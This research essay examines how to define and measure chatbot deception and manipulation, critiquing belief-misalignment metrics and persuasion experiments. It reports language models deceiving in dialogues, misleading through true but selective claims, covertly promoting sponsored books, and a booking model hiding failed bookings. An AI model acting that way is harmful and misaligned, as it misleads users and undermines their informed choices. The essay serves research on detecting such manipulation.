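For the 2025 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues generated more than 24,000 dialogues in which one language model tried to persuade or bargain with another. In these dialogues, a seller invited a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asked someone to donate part of a $2 bonus, or two players divided up books, hats and balls. The researchers tested eight models, all released by 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1. Another model labeled each utterance as deceptive or not.

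They report that models deceived in about 26% of turns even when their instructions seemed benign. This figure matches the average share of utterances that a language model judge labeled deceptive in the four tasks, which ranged from 12% for nutrition to 40% for bargaining. It therefore doesn't measure how far anyone's beliefs moved.

The belief scores also depend on a language model's estimates. Abdulhai and colleagues used a model to estimate the listener's beliefs from the conversation instead of calculating them with the naive update. In their examples, each estimate is either 0 or 1.

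Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were, as a check on the measures. Misalignment correlated best with their ratings (0.79), followed by deceptive regret (0.74), the judge's count of deceptive utterances (0.67) and its count of false utterances (0.61). With only 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for misalignment's correlation is about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over deceptive regret could easily be due to chance.

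Measuring deception by its effects can reveal cases that counting lies misses. In one example, a shopper asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent tells her about its "responsive panel". The agent never quite lies, and the judge's count is zero. But the shopper ends up believing the laptop has all five features on her list when it lacks three, which gives a misalignment of 0.6.

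Another example is less convincing. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children, and Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the positive misalignment score to this omission. But according to the guessed beliefs, the donor already wrongly thought before the conversation that the charity had helped 100 children, so this belief didn't change. The score rose because the donor supposedly came to believe that the charity had high overheads, and stopped believing in a planned community kitchen that the worker had described at length. The worker's evasions wouldn't be expected to produce either change.

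Instructions also don't always change the scores in the expected direction. In the house task, the average across the eight models was 0.43 by default, 0.40 when the seller was told to lie, and 0.47 when the seller was told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect when asked for honesty, but errors in the guessed beliefs could also explain the result. In the bargaining task, instructions to deceive raised the scores of most models, as expected.

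Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to be less deceptive in the house task by penalizing misalignment over whole conversations. Its misalignment score was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. A simpler method, fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues, reduced misalignment only to 0.25 but kept task success at 0.52.

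The 77.6% reduction in deception is hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores. Raw scores in the house task run from about −1 to 0.5, and the rescaled scores run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear, a seller who does not change the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs scores about 0.67. The standard model's 0.49 would then mean that its buyers ended up with more accurate beliefs. Training would still have helped, but the percentage would be meaningless because a seller with no effect on accuracy would score about 0.67 instead of 0.

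### Questions without a true answer

Measuring misalignment requires a list of facts, φ. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a brother, or whether prisons should punish or reform, may hold some false beliefs related to the question, but φ has no entry for the answer. We can then measure only how much the person's view changed, which isn't enough to distinguish good influence from bad.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* counts a shift from 60 to 90, or from 40 to 10, as a strengthening of the person's existing view. This measure doesn't require the question to have a true answer, but it also doesn't establish whether the person had good reason to become surer. *BASIL* (2025) tries to judge this for language models that defer to their users, by comparing a shift in belief with the shift Bayes' rule would produce. To do the same for a person, researchers would need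 to know how strongly she thinks each piece of evidence supports each answer. For a question such as whether she should forgive her brother, it's also unclear what would count as evidence.

One could put values back into the state as preferences. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) already defines persuasive output, whether rational or manipulative, by its tendency to shape, reinforce or change "behaviours, beliefs, or preferences". But one would then have to decide which self's preferences should count, as with recommender systems. Carroll and colleagues expected that any attempt to say which changes are harmful would be politically contentious.

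### Manipulation with true beliefs

Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Whether misalignment detects this depends on the list of facts. The friend's beliefs have become more accurate if the list contains only the crashes, but probably less accurate if it includes "this flight is dangerous". A designer therefore has to guess, before the conversation, which beliefs a speaker might distort. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), truthful posts also led 14 language models to confident conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

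A complete list doesn't fully solve the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to infer wrongly that it has many bedrooms. Suppose the buyer initially gives each feature a probability of 0.5, and thinks a house has a 0.9 chance of many bedrooms if it has many bathrooms and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. With ε at 0.05, the seller's statement raises her belief about bathrooms to 0.95 and her belief about bedrooms to 0.86. Her total distance from the truth falls from 1.00 to 0.91, so the seller appears slightly helpful, even if the buyer cares only about bedrooms. The 2024 version could detect the harm if she wasted an afternoon on a viewing she would otherwise have skipped. Abdulhai and colleagues left such links between facts out of their experiments because human raters would have found them hard to judge.

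Few other tests cover this kind of case. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 test for made-up content and nine test for omissions, but only three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none focuses on them.

In other cases, no false belief arises. Klenk discusses a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into giving to charity. It might say that children are hungry, that $2 would buy a meal and that the person can easily afford it. If all this is true and the donor believes it, misalignment falls, and the chatbot is rated the same as one that calmly listed the facts.

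Adding emotions to the state would only partly help. Kenton and colleagues describe an account on which manipulation can induce faulty desires and emotions as well as false beliefs. But a manipulator can also use an appropriate emotion, such as someone's guilt about a promise they broke.

Another option is to look for the guilt trip itself, but that would identify the tactic without showing its effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied 1,035 conversations and found that the manipulative tactics existing methods detected did not correspond to how much people's beliefs changed.

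### Confidence without evidence

A chatbot can also make people more confident in a claim without giving them any new reason to believe it. The naive listener is especially vulnerable to this if she treats each repetition as a separate report. Hearing the claim once raises her confidence from 0.5 to 0.95, and hearing it again raises it to 0.997.

The misalignment score for this kind of influence depends on whether the user already happened to lean toward the truth. Suppose a user is 60% sure that vaccines are safe, and a chatbot tells her she's right without giving any evidence. As a naive listener, she becomes 97% sure, and the chatbot gets credit for bringing her closer to the truth. If it had given the same reassurance to someone who was 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, it would have received an equally large penalty.

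Across many users, the credits and penalties can cancel out. When Chandra and colleagues simulated constant flattery, about half the naive users ended up nearly certain of the truth and the rest nearly certain of the falsehood. Their average distance from the truth was 0.5 before and after the conversation, so the chatbot's average score is zero, the same as if it had said nothing.

The result holds more generally in the model of Batista and Griffiths, where flattery does not change the average belief in any hypothesis. Because each fact is either 0 or 1, the distance from the truth rises or falls linearly with the belief, so the average distance does not change either.

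Squaring each distance before averaging would fix this problem. In the vaccine simulation, the average would rise from 0.25 to about 0.5, because squaring penalises a confident error more than it rewards an equally confident correct belief. But the squared measure would still reward a chatbot for baseless reassurance whenever the user happened to be right. It also requires beliefs measured in degrees, such as ratings from 0 to 100. If a model can only output 0 or 1, the user who went from 60% to 97% sure would probably be recorded as a 1 both times.

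## Measuring belief change in real participants

Abdulhai and colleagues had a language model guess what a simulated buyer believed. Researchers can ask a human participant directly what she believes, usually by having her rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The difference between the ratings may not reflect the conversation's effect, because a rating can change for unrelated reasons.

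### Asking for a number

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied how talking with an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing. A language model restated each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). In the standard version, participants then talked with a model that argued against the theory and rated the same sentence again.

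A rating of 80 on this scale means high confidence in a factual claim. In political studies, it usually means strong agreement with a policy. Confidence and agreement differ because people can be certain that they support a policy only mildly, so 20-point shifts in the two kinds of study aren't equivalent.

The wording of the statement participants rate matters too. If it includes the evidence a participant cited, a lower rating may mean only that she has given up that evidence. Timing could also matter, because explaining a belief can expose gaps in it before the chatbot has said anything. Costello and colleagues changed the wording in one condition and the timing in another, and the conversations still reduced belief.

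Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The reduction in belief persisted when Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. This is some evidence against the problem, but participants who had already guessed the aim would have learned nothing new. In a more informative condition, the model still said the theory was false and tried to persuade people, but its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoning. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers should have lowered their ratings anyway, but the effect was much smaller.

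Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. Suppose some people's ratings vary evenly between 40 and 60 from day to day, and a study admits only those who start at 50 or above. The people admitted from this group will average 55 on the first rating and 50 on the second, a 5-point drop even if nothing influenced them. Costello and colleagues admitted only people at 50 or above, so in their second experiment they added a control group that talked with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Any drop in that group can't be due to arguments about the conspiracy theory.

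Ratings are also capped at 100, so a person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, however persuasive the chatbot is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders on British political issues. The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement. This difference may partly reflect how far each group's ratings could rise.

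An average can hide how the change was distributed. A mean shift of 10 points could come from everyone moving 10 points, or from one person in five moving 50 while the rest did not move. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), most distributions of belief shifts had a second, smaller peak around 50 points, which came from people who switched sides.

### Money, signatures and time

Some researchers check participants' ratings against actions that require some commitment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

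The effects on petition signing were almost uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the persuasive conversation in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did.

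Even real actions are limited measures of belief change. Signing a petition takes little effort, and participants often donate from a bonus the researchers have just given them. In the comparison with human persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

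In the same project, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the effect lasted by asking 2,782 people to rate their attitudes again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That argument supports treating the remaining 1.9 points as real change, but the other 11 could have been real changes that faded or insincere answers.

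Shorter follow-ups give mixed results. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI initially corrected misconceptions better than textbook passages did, but its advantage had shrunk after two months. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found no detectable fading of the effect after 14 days. It measured a general willingness to admit one might be wrong, which may last longer than an opinion on a single issue.

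### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* combined ratings with tasks that appeared to have real stakes. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country, some participants considered a public policy, others an investment and others a health supplement.

About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked with the model for at least five turns. In the explicit steering condition, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In the non-explicit condition, it had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information.

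| Domain | What participants rated | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money (UK amounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as live facial recognition by police | Sign a petition | Donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Invest some of a £1 bonus in the chosen split |
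| Health | Preference between two supplements | Talk to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

The study measured belief change in two ways on a scale from 0 to 100. For people who started on the model's side, or at exactly 50, a belief counted as *strengthened* if it moved at least halfway to the model's end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80, while someone who started at 90, with less room to move, had to reach only 95. For people who started on the other side, a belief counted as *flipped* if it crossed 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a much larger move from 10 to 49 did not.

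The results are odds ratios relative to the cards. In finance, for example, 153 people (35%) flipped after reading the cards and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. With the model under explicit steering, 327 (65%) flipped and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or 3.44. A ratio of 1 means that the odds of flipping were the same with the model and the cards, and † marks a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

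| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46† | 4.76† | 1.04 |
| Belief strengthened | Non-explicit | 1.39† | 3.53† | 0.73† |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 2.10† | 3.44† | 1.42† |
| Belief flipped | Non-explicit | 1.83† | 3.05† | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34† | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Commitment in principle | Non-explicit | 1.25† | 1.16 | 1.05 |
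| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52† | 1.16 |
| Commitment of money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38† | 1.02 |

The model changed beliefs more than the cards did in public policy and finance, but its effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. It increased petition signing but not donations, and investment but not requests for advice. The petition result may partly reflect the change in beliefs, because participants saw only petitions that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it also matched the model's goal. The model moved more people to its side, so more people could give a signature that counted.

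On health, oddly, 50% of participants strengthened their belief with non-explicit steering, significantly fewer than the 58% who did so after reading the cards. Google DeepMind suggests that the health cards, which were written to look like focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because of its safety training.

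The raw percentages support the first explanation. The cards strengthened belief in 17% of participants in finance, 47% in public policy and 58% in health. With explicit steering, the figures were 49%, 56% and 59%. The model therefore strengthened belief more often in health than in finance, and its odds ratio in finance is as high as 4.76 mainly because the cards strengthened so few participants' beliefs there. However, the model produced more flips in finance than in the other domains, even in absolute terms.

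In the public policy domain, explicit instructions to manipulate made manipulative cues more than three times as common but did not significantly change any of the four outcomes. Across all domains, explicit steering differed significantly from non-explicit steering in only three of twelve comparisons.

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make commitments, both in principle and with money. Differences between the UK and the US were less common. These comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so they don't show whether the model was more or less persuasive in India. The policies and funds also differed between countries. Still, measuring only beliefs would have ranked the countries differently from measuring only actions.

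### Facts as a means of persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive in a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on three 0 to 100 items before and after the conversation. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference in final opinion between the people it tried to persuade and a control group. For the first set, they chose issues with moderate public support to avoid ceiling and floor effects.

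Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could matter more. Persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different post-training.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models directly for persuasion. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect. They had more success with a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. The training explicitly rewarded belief change,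 an incentive that researchers worry might arise from user feedback.

Some versions of personalisation used the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and others also used details such as age and political party. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. Most of the persuasion in this study therefore came from techniques that worked on people in general.

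Giving a lot of information was the most effective of these habits. Models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values were less effective than instructions to use facts. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers assigned instructions at random, but the instructions changed more than the number of claims, so the 0.3 figure doesn't isolate the effect of adding a claim. In the conspiracy experiment, removing facts removed much of the effect, which makes it more likely that facts cause some of the persuasion.

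When the models gave more information, it was often less accurate. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate under instructions to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims, because telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. In the most persuasive conversations, which moved opinion by 15.9 points, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

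After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect on people's opinions remained. The ratings would be the same whether people kept a changed opinion because of a good argument, a false statistic or the impression that one side had more to say.

### A small study of moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot could change the moral judgments of 53 people in Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. Each participant rated how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For half of the actions, a chatbot then tried to change the rating in a five-minute conversation. For the other half, it discussed a neutral subject. Participants rated each action again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more about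 two weeks later.

If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, for strictness.

| Condition | Participants | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral subject | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and grew. The growth is doubtful, because ratings two weeks after the conversation did not differ significantly from those just after it.

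Regression to the mean could account for some of the change, because the first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. Unusually high ratings would tend to fall and unusually low ones to rise without any persuasion. The flat average in the neutral condition can't rule this out, since high and low ratings could have drifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral condition by initial rating. Neither half changed significantly in the first few minutes, which supports an immediate effect of the chatbot. By the follow-up, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen significantly, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, so some of the apparently lasting leniency would probably have appeared without the chatbot's persuasion.

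The immediate effect may have another explanation. The chatbot argued against whichever side of the midpoint a participant started on, except when they started at exactly 5. Five minutes of thinking about an action might make extreme judgments more moderate whatever the chatbot says. Participants in the neutral condition didn't discuss the action at all, so that condition can't rule this out. A chatbot that discussed the action without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

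The effect on punishment was weak and inconsistent. Participants who became more lenient about an action did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought it deserved. Teng and colleagues also infer that people didn't notice the persuasion, because they rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to change her mind.

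### Can one number be the state?

The formal definitions need a state that a system can change, and a 0 to 100 belief rating is attractive because researchers can measure it. But the size of a change doesn't show whether the person learned something or was misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 1,092 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size.

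Asking people whether they learned something wouldn't solve the problem. Participants whom the model had argued into a conspiracy theory reported getting more new information and better arguments from it than those it had argued out of one. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

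When a question has a true answer, belief misalignment can distinguish the two cases by the direction of the change, but it wouldn't identify how the change came about. When Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for the conspiracy theories still raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. Only about 6% of its claims were clearly false under the instruction, so true but selective evidence may account for much of the increase.

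A single rating also can't serve as a state in a Markov decision process, because a state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Suppose two people both rate a policy at 70. One has felt that way for years, and the other was at 57 until a chatbot persuaded her this morning. If the change fades at the average rate in the ten-month follow-up, she will end up at about 59, while the first person will probably stay near 70. The rating also does little to predict whether either of them would sign a petition, since effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated.

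Designers could add variables for how long someone has held a belief, why she holds it and how ready she is to act on it. They might also need one for how well she can judge claims on her own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), a chatbot corrected people's mistaken beliefs during conversations, but their accuracy at judging new items without the chatbot declined over four weeks. Ratings taken during the conversations would have recorded only the improvement.

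For definitions based on preference shift, comparing participants' ratings with a control group's can at least show that a conversation changed people's views, and by roughly how much. Definitions that require a flaw in the influence need more than ratings. Suppose two people's ratings rise from 50 to 80, one because a chatbot gave her accurate crime statistics and the other because it gave him invented ones. Any formula that uses only the ratings will give the same result for both conversations.

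## Utterances as actions

A definition can separate accurate statistics from invented ones only if it considers what the chatbot said as well as how far the listener's rating moved. A recommender's action is to show an item from a catalogue. It may show the same item to thousands of people, so the platform can estimate the item's effect by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't. A chatbot writes its own messages and sends most of them only once.

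The number of possible messages is enormous. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021), a study of text adventure games, gives 240 billion possible four-word commands for a game with a 700-word vocabulary. The same calculation gives about 10¹⁴² possible 50-word messages. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction* (2018) reports that datasets covering many topics usually have vocabularies of more than 10,000 words. With a vocabulary that large, there are at least 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word messages. Nearly all of these strings are nonsense, but even ten sensible options for each word would allow 10⁵⁰ messages. Ten billion people each reading one message a second for a century would read only about 3 × 10¹⁹.

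According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), developers who train language models usually treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, and Llama-3 has about 128,000 possible tokens at each step. Tokens recur constantly, so researchers could estimate the average effect of each one, but that average would mean little because a token such as "most" appears in both sales pitches and bus timetables. Some newer methods replace tokens with a small set of actions that a neural network learns, but these actions may not match tactics that a person would recognise.

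### When two wordings are the same action

Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploiting user tampering compares the actions of two policies. Two separately trained chatbots will nearly always word an answer differently, so on a literal reading of the test, almost any chatbot would count as exploiting user tampering. Anyone who applies the test has to decide which differences in wording matter.

*A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021) describes systems that learn to ignore commands that leave the game's state unchanged, and others that pick a template and fill in the blanks. If running a text game shows that "take lamp" and "pick up lamp" lead to the same state, they can count as one action. This test isn't possible in conversation, because nobody can return a person to her earlier state of mind and try the other wording.

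Grouping messages by the facts they assert would put the surgeon's "90% survival" and "10% fatality" together, even though they affect patients differently. Grouping messages by their effects is circular, because researchers need the groups to measure those effects.

Social scientists face the same difficulty when they study how candidates' biographies affect voters. Each biography is unique, so *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) uses a codebook function, *g*, to assign each text to a category, such as "mentions military service." Egami and colleagues argue that the right *g* depends on the research question.

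The choice of codebook can determine whether a model's behaviour appears to have changed. When a filter stopped the booking model from lying about failed bookings, the model began to talk users out of booking. Researchers would find a large change if they coded for false statements, but none if they coded for whether the assistant disclosed the error.

Text can also be coded in so many ways that some codebooks will show an effect by chance. Egami and colleagues therefore recommend developing the codebook on one part of the data and estimating effects only once, on the rest.

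### The same sentence to different listeners

The statement "Most people in your position choose this" may be true regardless of who hears it. It tells a patient something useful if she has just asked what others usually do, but if she has already declined the treatment twice, she may take it as a hint that she is being difficult.

A Markov decision process can represent the difference by including the listener and the earlier conversation in the state. The definition would then apply to a message in its situation, such as a particular sentence said to a particular patient at a particular point. But the same message recurs in exactly the same situation even less often than it recurs overall, so researchers can't estimate its effect there from repeated use.

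A sentence's effect can also depend on its position. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalysed a survey experiment on whether the United States should support protesters in Hong Kong. Fong and Grimmer, who ran the experiment, had combined arguments at random into short texts. More than 500,000 texts were possible and about 4,000 people took part, so over 99% of the possible texts had no reader. Nakamura and Imai looked at 2,085 people who each read two sentences. A reminder that US law commits the country to preserving Hong Kong's autonomy changed people's support much more when it came first than when it came second.

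### Influence beyond the stated facts

In the plane crash example from Carroll and colleagues, the friend assumes there is a reason for bringing up crashes now and concludes that her flight is dangerous. Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without asserting it. The same list of crashes in a lecture on aviation history would carry no warning about today's flight. Framing and emphasis can also steer a customer without any false claim, as when a shop assistant describes one coat at length and another in three words.

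A fact-checker who took these sentences one at a time would find nothing wrong. *DECOR* (2026) uses a broader check based on Information Manipulation Theory, which treats deception as a hidden breach of listeners' expectations that a speaker will give enough information and that it will be true, relevant and clear. Its accuracy score, the chance that it ranks a deceptive reply above an honest one, was 0.989 for healthcare and 0.891 for education. The paper attributes the difference to omissions and distortions being easier to detect when a topic involves concrete claims, such as a drug's side effects. An audit has less to check when the influence comes from raising the subject at all.

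### Comparing whole policies

Researchers can judge the policy that produces a chatbot's messages instead of judging each message. They randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot and compare the outcomes, so they don't have to decide which words made the difference. This approach suits the definitions built for recommenders, several of which already compare policies. It also limits how much a single accident during training affects the result.

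*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 books and chose one to receive. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books to promote as "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked with one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model's recommendations appeared in a row that participants could swipe through.

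| Condition | What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Put sponsored books at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | Put sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, open persuasion | Also argued for the sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, disclosed persuasion | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
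| Chat, subtle persuasion | Argued for the sponsored books while hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving the placement from search to chat had no significant effect, but telling the model to argue for the sponsored books added 34 percentage points. In a recommender's terms, the system took the same action in the chat placement and open persuasion conditions, because it put sponsored books first in both. A definition that counts only items and their order as actions would therefore miss nearly all of the influence in this experiment.

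The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points compared with open persuasion, a difference that could be due to chance. Subtle persuasion was 20.5 points less effective than open persuasion but 13.8 points more effective than placement in chat. The disclosed and subtle conditions ran two weeks after the other three, so random assignment doesn't fully protect comparisons between the earlier and later conditions.

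The accuracy figures count anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of people in the open persuasion condition reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the model had favoured.

Participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. However, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average no worse than the others, and participants had little reason to give them up more often. When participants learned the experiment's purpose, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search condition.

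The policy is unusually easy to judge here because the experimenters wrote the model's instructions. The model had to promote randomly selected books, so an aim of showing readers good reasons can't explain which books it praised. That fits Klenk's definition of manipulation as indifference, whether or not any particular sentence looks manipulative.

However, policy comparisons can miss harm to a minority of users. Salvi and colleagues chose groups of about 400 to detect differences of around 10 points. A chatbot that manipulated only 2% of its users, like one of the models trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings, could change the average by at most 2 points. Developers also can't use the comparison to identify which messages to block.

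The effects of what a speaker says are hard to measure from individual conversations, even when the speaker is human. A counsellor might, for example, offer more encouragement when a conversation is already going well, which would make encouragement look more helpful than it is. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020), which studies counsellors on a support platform, therefore examines how their general tendencies relate to outcomes, instead of relying on what they did in each conversation.

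### Coding messages into strategies

Salvi and colleagues coded each book description for eleven strategies to find out how the models had persuaded people. With this coding, two descriptions count as the same action if they use the same strategies, so actions can recur. The coding also records more than a list of asserted facts, such as the one Abdulhai and colleagues used for houses. Other researchers train classifiers to detect rhetorical techniques.

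Under open persuasion, the models used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They linked sponsored books to the user's stated tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats to the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. They rarely made claims that the catalogue data contradicted.

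Caveats about the alternatives were the strongest predictor of a user choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the alternatives and appeals to the user's tastes. A flat description may contain nothing false or emotional. It steers people only because the model describes another book more warmly, so anyone who reads it on its own would miss the influence.

Flat descriptions were also the hardest strategy to code. Agreement between the two human coders averaged 0.87 across the eleven strategies but was 0.67 for this one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

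The codes also left out length and tone, which mattered. Differences in strategy accounted statistically for 11.8 of the 20.5 points between open and subtle persuasion. Adding measures of length and tone reduced the unexplained gap from 8.8 points to 1.7. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others under open persuasion and 29 words longer under subtle persuasion.

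Coding utterances by strategy doesn't remove the problem of different listeners. The social proof strategy covers remarks that use a book's popularity as a reason to read it, but not remarks that report popularity as a neutral fact. "Most people in your position choose this" could be either, so the coder has to make the judgement that the code was supposed to replace. Appeals to a reader's tastes are also ambiguous, since a good bookseller makes them honestly.

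The links between the models' strategies and users' choices may not be causal, because the models adapted their strategies to each conversation. A user who mentions her favourite authors gives the model more information to use, and she may also be easier to persuade. Salvi and colleagues therefore describe the links as associations.

### Text as treatment

Social scientists have developed "text as treatment" methods for estimating the causal effect of one property of a text. Suppose a charity wants to know whether guilt appeals raise donations. Suppose also that a guilt appeal adds 4 pence to the average donation, and naming a particular child adds 10 pence. Of the messages with a guilt appeal, 80% name a child, compared with 30% of the rest. If the charity assigns messages to readers at random, the average donation will be 4 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 9 pence higher for messages with guilt appeals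 than for those without. To isolate the 4 pence effect of guilt, the charity has to compare messages that all name a child, or messages that all don't.

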